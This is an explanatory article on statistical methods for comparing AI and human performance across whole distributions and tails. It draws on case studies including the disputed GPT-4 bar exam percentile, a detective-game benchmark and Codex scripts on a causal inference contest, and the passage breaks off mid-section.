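# Comparing AI and Human Performance Across the Whole Distribution, Including the Tails

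## How two performance distributions are compared at their percentiles

Researchers usually compare an AI system with people by comparing averages, such as the system's mean exam score with the human candidates' mean, or its accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) with that of a few hired testers. Averages work well when every result matters in proportion to its size. But in surgery, driving or banking, the worst case in a hundred can matter more than the other ninety-nine combined, so the comparison has to cover the *performance distribution*, which is the full set of results that a system or a group of people produces, with how often each result occurs.

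Most of the tools for comparing two performance distributions are older than modern AI. In the 1970s, statisticians worked out how to describe the gap between two whole distributions, and around 2000, finance researchers defined measures of rare, heavy losses. The formulas apply to AI almost unchanged, but the idea of a population applies less well, because a thousand answers from one model are a different kind of sample from the answers of a thousand people.

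### Percentiles, percentile ranks and the worst share of results

Let $L$ be the loss on a task, a number that measures how bad the result is (money lost, errors made, minutes of delay), with 0 for a perfect result. The distribution function

$$F(x) = P(L \le x)$$

gives the share of results with a loss of at most $x$. A percentile, or quantile, reads the same function backwards:

$$Q(p) = \text{the smallest } x \text{ with } F(x) \ge p.$$

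The 95th percentile of losses, $Q(0.95)$, is the smallest loss such that at least 95% of results are at or below it. The extreme ends of a distribution are its tails. Since a large loss is a poor result, the upper tail of loss is the lower tail of quality. This matters when one study reports scores and another reports errors.

A *percentile rank* answers a different question. It takes a single AI score $s$ and gives the share of a human group that scores below it:

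$$R(s) = \frac{\text{number of people scoring below } s}{\text{number of people}}.$$

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes this measure for ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then place each system on the human distribution for each faculty.

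The percentile rank depends as much on the human group, the *reference population*, as on the score. Suppose adults' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and a system scores one standard deviation above the adult mean. Its percentile rank among adults is 84. Among specialists whose mean is one standard deviation higher, with the same spread, the same score has a rank of 50. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits their question about general intelligence, but it would be a poor choice for a hospital deciding between a program and a radiologist.

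A percentile rank also leaves out the AI's own spread. A *percentile-by-percentile comparison* keeps it by comparing the AI's 5th, 50th or 95th percentile with the same percentile of the human distribution. The spread can matter a lot. In an invented example of 100 tasks, an AI system loses 0 on 98 tasks and 40 on each of the other 2, while people lose 1 on 60 tasks and 2 on the other 40.

| Measure of loss | AI | People | Smaller loss |
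|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 1.4 | AI |
| Median (50th percentile) | 0 | 1 | AI |
| 95th percentile | 0 | 2 | AI |
| 99th percentile | 40 | 2 | People |
| Average of the worst 5% | 16 | 2 | People |

An evaluator who stopped at the 95th percentile would pick the AI on every measure. The last row shows why a percentile alone is a weak measure of a tail, because it marks where the tail begins but doesn't describe the results beyond that point.

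The measure in that row is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss among the worst stated share of results. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, developed it for investment portfolios as an alternative to value at risk, which is finance's name for a percentile of loss. For the worst share $q$ the formula averages all the percentiles in the tail:

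$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} Q(u)\,du.$$

With 100 equally likely tasks and $q = 0.05$, this is the mean of the five largest losses. The AI's five largest losses are 40, 40, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 16.

Ties call for some care here. Averaging every result at or above the AI's 95th percentile would take in all 100 tasks, since that percentile is 0, and would give 0.8. Averaging only the results strictly above it would give 40. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed continuous losses, for which all these readings agree. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, sorted out the general case with a definition that counts exactly the worst share and splits a tied group where necessary. That version gives 16. They also proved it equal to a formula from the earlier work,

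$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q = \min_a \left\{ a + \frac{E[\max(0,\, L-a)]}{q} \right\},$$

and in the example the minimum for the AI lies at $a = 0$, where the expression is $0.8/0.05 = 16$.

Acerbi and Tasche's second reason to prefer the tail average was that its estimate converges as the sample grows, while the estimate of a percentile may not. Exactly 98% of the AI's results are 0 and the next result is 40, so any number between 0 and 40 separates the best 98% from the worst 2%. If an evaluator estimates the 98th percentile from fresh samples of such a distribution, the estimate keeps jumping between 0 and 40 however large the samples are. Losses that are mostly zero with a few disasters are common in tests of AI systems, so this problem matters in practice.

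A percentile of the total loss across several tasks can also be worse than the sum of the single-task percentiles. The AI's 95th percentile loss on one task is 0. Across three independent tasks, each with the same 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9%, so the 95th percentile of the AI's total loss is 40. For people it is 6, three times their single-task figure of 2. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR for a total is never worse than the sum of the individual CVaRs.

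### When one distribution dominates another

Sometimes no choice between these measures is necessary. Distribution A has *first-order stochastic dominance* over B when it is at least as good at every percentile, which for losses means

$$Q_A(p) \le Q_B(p) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Anyone who prefers smaller losses, however they weigh large ones against small ones, then has no reason to choose B. *Second-order stochastic dominance* is a weaker condition. It requires

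$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(A) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_q(B) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

and it guarantees that every risk-averse judge finds A at least as good, a risk-averse judge being one to whom each further unit of loss matters at least as much as the one before. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, set out both relations for comparing one language model with another. Their scores are qualities, where larger is better, so their inequalities point the other way.

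Neither side dominates in the 100-task example. First-order dominance fails in both directions because the AI is better at the median and worse at the 99th percentile. Second-order dominance also fails in both directions, because the AI has the higher CVaR at the worst 5% and people have the higher CVaR at $q = 1$, where CVaR is the mean. The two CVaR curves cross at the worst 40%, where both equal 2. A judge who looks at the worst 10% of results should therefore choose people, and one who looks at the worst 60% should choose the AI. A judge who averages squared losses should also choose people, since that average is 32 for the AI and 2.2 for people. Two consistent risk-averse judges can therefore disagree.

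Strict dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample because it must hold at every percentile. Nitsure and colleagues therefore use a relaxed version that measures how badly a claim of dominance fails. They square the gap between the two quantile functions at each percentile, add up the squares, and calculate the share of the total that comes from percentiles where the claim is false. In the example, the total is 31.0. The top 2% of losses, where the AI is worse by 38, account for $38^2 \times 0.02 = 28.9$ of it. The claim that the AI dominates is thus 93% violated, and the claim that people dominate is only 7% violated, although the AI has the smaller loss over 98% of the distribution. The second-order version applies the same calculation to running totals taken from the worst result upwards. By this measure, the claim is 52% violated for the AI and 48% for people. Squaring gives rare,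 large losses great weight, and using running totals reduces that weight. An evaluator who chooses between the two versions after seeing the data can therefore largely determine the verdict.

The choice of method considerably changed the ranking of at least one real model. Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic quality measures on 5,000 samples. The language model Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common benchmark statistic based on how often one model beats the others, but fell close to last under the dominance rankings because its worst outputs were so poor.

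### The shift function

A single yes or no on dominance loses the detail of where two distributions part. If an AI system's losses were simply the human losses minus half a point, one number would describe the whole difference. Usually no one number will do. Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, showed that for continuous distributions there is essentially one function that will. Add $\Delta(x)$ to each value $x$ in the first group and the results follow the distribution of the second. With people as the first group and the AI as the second,

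$$\Delta(x) = Q_{AI}(F_{H}(x)) - x.$$

If $x$ is the human loss at percentile $p$, the expression becomes $Q_{AI}(p) - Q_{H}(p)$, the gap between the AI and human losses at that percentile. A graph of this gap is called the *shift function*, which Rousselet, Pernet and Wilcox (2017) recommended to neuroscientists in *Beyond differences in means*.

A tutorial by Rousselet (2020) shows that the shift function can reveal differences between distributions that a t-test, the standard test for a difference between means, does not distinguish. He simulated pairs of groups with 300 values each, and in two of the pairs the t-test found a clear difference. For one pair, the shift function showed about the same difference at all nine deciles (the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile). For the other, the difference was near zero up to the median and then grew steadily. If the values were losses,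 the first pattern would mean that one group did a little worse throughout, and the second that it matched the other group on ordinary tasks but did worse on tasks that go badly.

Deciles can miss a reversal in the tails, which matters because Rousselet reads a difference in the same direction at all the deciles as a sign of first-order dominance. In the 100-task example, the AI's gap to people is −1 at the first six deciles and −2 at the last three, so the AI appears to do better everywhere on a decile plot. It does worse above the 98th percentile, where the gap is +38, but the plot stops at the 90th percentile. A shift function used to judge tails therefore has to include percentiles in the tails.

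The graph also shows why the mean is misleading. The area under the shift function equals the difference between the two means, which in the example is $-1 \times 0.60 - 2 \times 0.38 + 38 \times 0.02 = -0.6$. The disasters contribute +0.76 and the 38% just below them contribute −0.76. These cancel, so the AI's lead on the mean equals the contribution of the easiest 60%.

### People, tasks and runs

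So far the spread of results has had no stated origin. It has three: some people are better than others, some tasks are harder than others, and the same person or system can do better or worse on another try. For person $i$ on task $j$ at attempt $r$, a simple model is

$$L_{ijr} = m + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijr},$$

where $m$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ the person's general ability, $b_j$ the task's difficulty, $c_{ij}$ that person's particular trouble with that task, and $e_{ijr}$ the luck of the attempt.

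The human figures in the example, 60% ones and 40% twos, could come from differences between tasks, people or attempts. Everyone may lose 1 on the easier tasks and 2 on the harder ones. Alternatively, 60% of people may always lose 1 and the rest always lose 2, in which case an employer can reduce losses by hiring from the first group. Or each attempt may have a 60% chance of losing 1 and a 40% chance of losing 2, whoever makes it, in which case hiring will not help. The pooled distribution is identical in all three cases, and so is the AI's percentile rank by average loss. The AI's average is 0.8 and no person's can be below 1, so it outranks every person even though its worst results are twenty times as bad as the worst human result.

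For one AI model, the ability term is constant, so all the spread in its scores comes from tasks and from *runs*, which are independent attempts at a task. Runs differ, sometimes greatly, because language models pick their words partly at random. Burnell and colleagues rightly treat this variation as noise in the estimate of one system's capability. Even many runs don't provide the information that a group of test-takers would, because ability doesn't vary between runs.

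A person who scores at the 5th percentile will probably do badly again next week, so it makes sense to train or replace them, whereas a model's run at the 5th percentile is bad luck, and the next run is a fresh draw from the same distribution. All runs of a model also come from the same training, so they share its blind spots. If the model misreads a certain kind of question, it may fail on all of a thousand runs, while some of a thousand people with different schooling would probably get it right. More runs reduce the uncertainty about this model on these tasks, but they provide no evidence about how the next model will do and little about tasks outside the test.

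The shared blind spots have a price in statistical terms. With $m$ runs on each task and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs on the same task, $n$ results carry about as much information about the average failure rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Fifty runs on each of 100 tasks make 5,000 results. At a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 196.

AI runs are easier to repeat than human attempts, so a user who can recognise a good answer may take the best of $k$ attempts (*best of k*). The chance that the best of $k$ independent attempts on a task beats the $p$-th percentile of single attempts is $1 - p^k$, with $p$ as a fraction. Half the time, the best of ten runs lies above the 93rd percentile of single runs. Comparing the best of ten runs with one attempt per person gives the AI ten tries and each person only one. It would be fairer to compare it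 with the best of ten tries by one person, or the best of one try each by ten people, though these two comparisons will generally give different answers.

### Equal distributions with different failures

If the AI and the people each lose 40 on 2 of the 100 tasks and nothing on the other 98, their distributions are the same. Every percentile and every CVaR matches, and the shift function is zero throughout. The AI and the people may still fail on the same two tasks or on four different ones.

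If the AI and humans fail on the same tasks, a human reviewer is likely to miss what the AI misses, and so adds little. If they fail on different tasks, sending each task to whichever side handles it would remove all the losses. The task-by-task differences in score distinguish the two cases. They are 0 on every task in the first case, and +40 on two tasks, −40 on two and 0 on ninety-six in the second. The mean of these paired differences always equals the difference of the means, but no such rule holds for percentiles, so the two separate distributions can't replace results from both sides on the same tasks.

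In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between human-level performance, which matches human accuracy, and human-like performance, which also has similar errors and a similar pattern of uncertainty and disagreement. They add that copying human errors may be counterproductive on tasks with a correct answer, such as proving theorems. This argument can be extended to teams of people and machines, which benefit when their members make different errors, provided somebody knows where those errors occur.

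### How many results a tail needs

The example has also treated its 100 tasks as everything there is. In practice they are a sample. If $n$ independent results come from a continuous distribution, the chance that none of them lies beyond the $p$-th percentile is $p^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, $n$ has to satisfy

$$1 - p^n \ge 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}.$$

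That takes 59 results for the 95th percentile, 299 for the 99th and 2,995 for the 99.9th.

The same reasoning applies to a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $f \approx 3/n$, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials. The AI in the example fails 2% of the time, so a fresh random sample of 100 tasks would have a 13% chance of containing no failures.

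These are the minimum numbers needed to observe the tail once. Measuring its shape is harder, as Wilcox and Rousselet (2023) showed by simulation in *A Quantile Shift Approach to Main Effects and Interactions*. They drew samples of 100,000 values from a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, and estimated its kurtosis, a measure that depends heavily on extreme values. Across 1,000 repetitions, 79% of the estimates were below the true value of 113.9, and the median estimate was 82. A typical sample from a heavy-tailed distribution makes the tail look lighter than it is because it contains too few of the rare extreme values.

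Their main simulations compared deciles between groups of 20 to 100. They estimated each decile from a weighted average of all the results and used resampling to compute an interval for the difference between groups. With 20 results per group, the tests at the first and ninth deciles produced false alarms more often than the nominal 5% of the time. Testing many percentiles also increases the chance of a false alarm. Nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one 37% of the time, and Wilcox and Rousselet recommend correcting for this. In their data from normal distributions, comparing means detected differences more often than comparing deciles, but comparing deciles did much better with lognormal data.

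The same arithmetic applies to human samples, and it usually limits them more because testing people costs more than running a system again. A group of 20 has only an 18% chance of including anyone from the top 1% of its population. If a system beats 19 of those 20, its estimated percentile rank is 95, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75 to 99.9. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

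The *worst case* is the worst result possible under stated conditions, including inputs that an opponent chooses. It differs from a low percentile of quality on a test sample. Someone who knows which two tasks the AI in the example fails can set only those two, and its failure rate is then 100%. The $3/n$ rule does not apply here because it assumes that tasks are sampled at random.

### The deployment margin

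A comparison with people does not settle whether a system is good enough. People may be worse than a use requires, or much better than it requires. What the user needs is the distance between the system's performance at a stated percentile and the required level, after an allowance for sampling error. *Deployment margin* will serve as a name for this, as a working definition rather than an established term. For losses,

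$$M(p) = T - U(p),$$

where $T$ is the largest loss that the use tolerates and $U(p)$ is an upper confidence bound on the system's loss at percentile $p$. A positive margin means room to spare.

Suppose the tolerance is 5. The AI's 95th percentile in the 100-task sample is 0, but $U(0.95)$ has to allow for luck. The probability that at most one of 100 independent results lies beyond the true 95th percentile is only 3.7%, so the second-largest observed loss is an upper bound at 95% confidence. That loss is 40 for the AI, which gives a margin of −35, and 2 for people, which gives a margin of 3. A sample of 100 tasks is too small to rely on the AI's good 95th percentile. With 200 tasks and four disasters, the same 2% rate, the bound would be the fifth-largest loss, which is 0. The AI would then have a margin of 5 at the 95th percentile, though it would still fall far short at the 99th.

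With 59 or fewer results, the bound on the 95th percentile has to be the largest loss observed. Evaluators can decide in advance how many results to collect, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, places a prospective analysis and a reporting plan before the evaluation is used.

### What a human baseline has to report

All these comparisons depend on human data, which is often the weaker half of the study. In *Position*, a paper on human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators often call models "super-human" based on baselines that are not rigorous or well documented enough to support a comparison. They call for rigour, so that the measured difference is real, and transparency, so that readers can judge the comparison for themselves. Drawing on measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation, they built a framework for designing,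 carrying out and reporting human baselines. They then condensed it into a checklist, used it to review 115 existing baselines, and found shortcomings in the methods.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a separate transparency standard for reports on chemical and biological risk tests, requires the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. It also requires performance statistics, the resources participants had during the test, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, evaluators must explain why in the report.

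The scoring key needs to be checked as carefully as the participants. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people a sample of 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social support. Participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on the social support items, where guessing would give 50%. A percentile comparison on those items would show a long tail of human failures, many of them probably on questions where the key was wrong or there was no single answer.

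Comparing tails requires individual results, each labelled with the person, task and attempt, rather than just a summary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts the mean as the human statistic without further justification, but a reader cannot use a mean to work out the 95th percentile or which tasks people failed.

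## The bar exam and later attempts to rank AI among people

The best-known percentile rank of an AI system is probably the one OpenAI announced for its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company claimed that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the figure. Martínez (2024) investigated where it came from in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance* and concluded that the same score could put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile or at the 45th, depending on which test takers it was compared with.

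GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use. Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays, and examiners scale each half to 200 points. OpenAI reported 158 for the multiple-choice half and 140 for the essays, for a total of 298 out of 400. The most common pass mark is 270.

OpenAI's technical report cited sources for its percentiles on other exams but none for the bar exam. The closest thing to a source was a draft paper by the people who had run the test, the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito and two colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext. They had given GPT-4 the July 2022 exam and scored it at 297 points, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Their paper gave the percentile only in a footnote, which cited a chart from "a recent exam administration".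 The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for it. The best-known unofficial ones come from Illinois, which released percentiles for a similar exam of its own until 2019. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identified the researchers' benchmark as the Illinois exam of February 2019, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

### One score, four ranks

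The February exam attracts people who failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters do much worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore about 34 points above the February median but only about 16 above the July median, and on the July chart it falls to about the 68th percentile.

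July candidates include some repeaters too, about 23% nationally. Nobody publishes a distribution for first-time takers alone, so Martínez built one. He assumed that scores follow a normal curve. The official mean for first-timers on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and since examiners scale the essays to match, he took 287.6 as the mean for the whole exam. He then worked out the standard deviation from the pass rate in New York, the state with the most candidates. If $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ the mean, and $z$ the point on a standard normal curve that has the failing share below it, then

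$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}.$$

His results imply a $\sigma$ of about 35 points. GPT-4's score is then $(298 - 287.6)/35 = 0.3$ standard deviations above the mean, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified, Martínez removed every score below 270, which is about 31% of first-timers. If $R$ is the share of first-timers below GPT-4 and $F$ the share below the pass mark, its rank among those who remain is

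$$\frac{R - F}{1 - F} = \frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} = 0.45.$$

| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers (Illinois) | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

(Martínez's abstract gives 48 for those who passed, which is what his conversion table lists for a score of 300.)

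The essay rank falls most in the last step because GPT-4's essay score was only slightly above 135, the cut-off Martínez used for each half of the exam. Most of the first-time takers it had beaten on the essays scored below 135, so removing them left few people ranked below it. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, ranked around the 2nd percentile among first-time takers, so the improvement between the two models was very large by any of these measures.

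### The reply and the remaining doubts

When a draft of the re-evaluation appeared in 2023, Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set back law students' learning. Either point could justify a somewhat higher rank, but the main objection was about the number of repeaters who take the exam in February, which these points don't address.

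The re-evaluation also has weaknesses. The Illinois exam was not identical to the one GPT-4 took, and the figures for first-timers depend on a normal curve and a borrowed standard deviation. Martínez's tables also imply a standard deviation of about 17.7 points for each half of the exam and 35 for the total, which is possible only if the two halves are perfectly correlated, and he says they are not. This inconsistency makes little difference, since a correlation of 0.7 would raise GPT-4's rank among first-timers by about one percentile point.

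The essay score is more doubtful than any of this. Official graders train together, follow a detailed rubric and mark a set of practice essays blind until their scores agree. Lawyers from the research team graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with sample "good" answers from Maryland, and at first they knew which answers GPT-4 had written. Nobody knows what score the Maryland answers received. The essay column in the table is therefore based on a score that trained examiners might have set higher or lower.

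The multiple-choice score held up much better. Martínez ran the questions 50 times under ten combinations of settings and prompts, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right on average, against 75.7% in the original test. But more drastic changes to the prompt changed its rank considerably. When simply asked to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% right, which would place it at the 48th percentile among those who passed. When the prompt included worked examples and more context, it got 79.5% right, which would place it at the 82nd. An AI's rank depends on how evaluators set it up as well as on whom they compare it with.

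The right reference population depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 could pass needs no percentile, because it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. A comparison with lawyers needs at least the last row of the table, which still ranks GPT-4 only among people who have just passed the exam. Martínez doubts that the exam is a good measure of legal work, for people or for AI, because it doesn't cover any particular state's law and its questions don't resemble what lawyers do.

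### Five players and a detective game

The bar exam dispute was about who belonged in the human group. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) used a well-defined but very small human group, and worked out how much uncertainty its small size adds to a rank.

They adapted a detective board game whose case texts, as far as they know, have never been online, so language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A player reads the introduction to a case, then visits its locations one at a time, answering the same questions after each visit. A grading program scores every answer from 0 to 3. The overall score is the average of the final score and the mean score along the way, so solving a case early raises it. The test has 11 cases with 37 questions. Five computer science undergraduates at University College London played all the cases for an hourly wage, with double pay for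 the best score on each case.

The students' overall scores were 1.80, 1.61, 1.55, 1.29 and 0.89. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, close to the students' mean of 1.43, and GPT-5 scored 2.10. Leelawat and Griffin fitted a normal curve to the five students' scores, which placed GPT-4.1 at the 53rd percentile and GPT-5 at the 98th.

They then estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result each time. Repeats are allowed, so a sample may include one student twice and another not at all. They resampled students, questions and the five runs of each model, first separately and then all together.

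| Resampled | 95% interval for GPT-5's rank | 95% interval for GPT-4.1's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| Questions | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| Runs | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

GPT-4.1's rank is very uncertain because five scores give only a rough estimate of the population mean. The model could be worse than nearly every student in the population or better than nine in ten. The students' scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, so the standard error of their mean is $0.35/\sqrt{5} = 0.16$. If the true mean is 0.16 higher than the sample mean, GPT-4.1's rank is 35, and if it is 0.16 lower, its rank is 69. Errors at least that large happen about a third of the time, and the standard deviation is uncertain too.

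The same errors matter less for GPT-5 because it is in the upper tail of the curve, where there are few people. A shift of 0.16 moves its rank only between 93 and 99. But this narrow range comes mostly from assuming a normal curve. The data directly show only that GPT-5 beat all five students, and without assuming a shape for the distribution, that result is compatible with a rank as low as 48. Resampling doesn't solve this problem, because no resampled group can contain a student better than the best of the five. Even if the normal curve is right, its mean and spread are estimated from only five scores, so the chance that GPT-5 would outscore the next student from the same population is about 92%.

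These intervals would narrow slowly with more students and hardly at all with more runs of the models. Cutting the standard error of the human mean to a quarter would take 80 students and, at about an hour per case, more than 900 hours of paid play. The students' effort may also have varied. Those who took longer scored considerably higher, and Leelawat and Griffin suspect that doubling only the winner's pay discouraged students who saw little chance of winning. If so, a better payment scheme would have lowered both models' ranks.

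### Recalibrating tests to the world population

A more ambitious plan is to give up local groups and compare AI with everybody. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose rating each test question by the share $p$ of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and turning that share into a difficulty level:

$$L = -\log_B p.$$

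With a base $B$ of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Each ability, such as attention or comprehension, has its own scale, so that an AI system's level on that scale would correspond to a known share of humanity.

No test has ever been given to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate how the whole world would do. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds correctly answered a question about walking speed on PISA, an international school test. The researchers give the models the question, a description of those students and the 19% figure, and ask what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly, considering age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

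To check the method, they gave models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or one country's pupils, and asked them to estimate the rate for the full test sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, five language models were off by 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's rate was used as the estimate. On PISA, the models were off by 8.7 to 11.2 points. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12.1 to 16.4 points, and only two of the five did better than the subgroup's rate, which was off by 12.9.

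The failures on TIMSS also followed a pattern. In a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the models' estimates of which questions were hard correlated at about 0.59 with the real results. In a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. Romero and colleagues argue that the method degrades predictably with cultural distance rather than at random. That is fair, but most of the world's people live culturally far from the countries where it works. The subgroups were also part of the samples that the models had to predict, which makes the check easier than the real task. Nobody can check the final step to the world population.

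Even where the method does best, its errors are serious for the tails. Level 2 means one person in a hundred and level 3 means one in a thousand, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. An average error of 3 points, if it applied to questions that hard, would be more than three times as large as that difference.

The recalibration does show that the same level on different original scales could differ greatly in difficulty for people. On the scale for the volume of work in a task, the fitted base was about 32, meaning that each step up divides the share of people who succeed by about 32. The base for the comprehension scale was 1.6. Three steps up therefore divide the share by more than 30,000 on the volume scale and by about 4 on the comprehension scale. These figures come from straight lines fitted to at most five averages, and some of the lines fit poorly, so the contrast between the scales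 is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Romero and colleagues note that using all of humanity as the standard also makes "human level" easier for an AI system to reach, because the world population includes babies and people with cognitive decline.

### DeepMind's two reference populations

Google DeepMind has tried two other comparison groups. *Levels of AGI*, its 2023 framework for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence, used percentiles of skilled adults. The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues uses the representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education mentioned earlier. For a skill that few people have, a system could rank near the top of that sample but be only average among skilled adults.

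The 2026 protocol ranks a system separately on each of ten cognitive faculties. It calls for private tasks, so that no system has trained on the answers, and an independent audit of the tasks and results. It also calls for people and systems to get the same instructions and access to tools. That last condition would have exposed one of the problems with the bar exam comparison. People take the exam from memory, while GPT-4, as Martínez notes, had absorbed a huge body of text in training and was in effect taking it with the books open.

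According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on any of the ten faculties will probably struggle with some real-world tasks, one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the real share is larger, but still well below half.

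To earn the top grade on a faculty, a system would have to outscore all of 299 randomly chosen people, by the rule for tails given earlier. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, so a system at that grade would need further scrutiny.

The protocol is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues published profiles of hypothetical systems, and many of the tests did not exist. When Google announced the framework, they launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where they saw the largest gaps in testing.

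### The spread behind a rank

All of these methods, from the Illinois chart to the ten faculties, reduce the AI's results to one score before comparing it with people. GPT-4 ranked at the 62nd percentile of first-time bar candidates overall, but at the 79th on multiple choice and the 42nd on essays. It got about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and its rank would be the same whether those were hard questions that most candidates miss or easy ones that few miss.

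In the detective game, each model's average score barely changed from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Scores varied much more from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.89, more than twice the spread between the students' averages. Both models also did worse relative to the students on longer cases, although the longest had only about 4,000 words. GPT-5's rank of 98 is based on its average over all 37 questions, so a user with one long case to solve could not rely on it.

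## A causal inference contest: twenty AI scripts and nine expert teams

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) looked at the spread of an AI system's results rather than ranking it by a single score. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI language model specialised in programming, the same statistical problem 20 times and compared the 20 programs it wrote with entries from a 2016 contest for statisticians. The experts did better on average, but the largest differences came from a few AI programs with extremely large errors.

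### The task and the entries

The contest tested causal inference, which here means estimating the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. People who take a medicine may be older or sicker than people who don't, so the difference between the two groups' average outcomes mixes the medicine's effect with the effects of age and illness. A statistician has to separate these effects using the data recorded about each person.

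For *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) built datasets in which they knew a treatment's true average effect on the treated cases. They took 58 characteristics of 4,802 cases from a large study of pregnancy and child development, then simulated who received the treatment and what the outcome was. They did this in 77 different ways and drew 100 datasets from each, 7,700 in all. The 58 characteristics included everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, so a good method could recover the effect.

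Entrants in the automated half of the contest had to write one script that could analyse any of these datasets, and they couldn't see the data. For each dataset, the script had to estimate the effect and give a 95% interval around the estimate. Codex received the same instructions. Perrett and colleagues compared its 20 scripts with nine entries from expert teams, six simple or old-fashioned methods included as a low baseline, and nine later entries. The organisers built most of the later entries after seeing the results, by combining parts of the best methods.

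The main measure of loss is the *root mean squared error* (RMSE). It squares a script's error on each dataset, averages the squares and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{7700}\sum_{i=1}^{7700}\left(\frac{\text{estimate}_i - \text{truth}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the outcome in dataset $i$, so the result is in standard deviations. The median true effect was 0.68 and half of the effects lay between 0.57 and 0.79, so a script that always estimated an effect of zero would have an RMSE of about 0.7. Most contest methods had an RMSE of about 0.05 or less. *Interval coverage* is the share of datasets in which the interval contains the true effect. It should be 95%, with intervals as short as possible.

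### The scripts at their percentiles

Three of the 20 scripts crashed. Eight had errors similar to those of middling contest entries, and four had somewhat larger errors. The other five had RMSEs of 3.07, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion.

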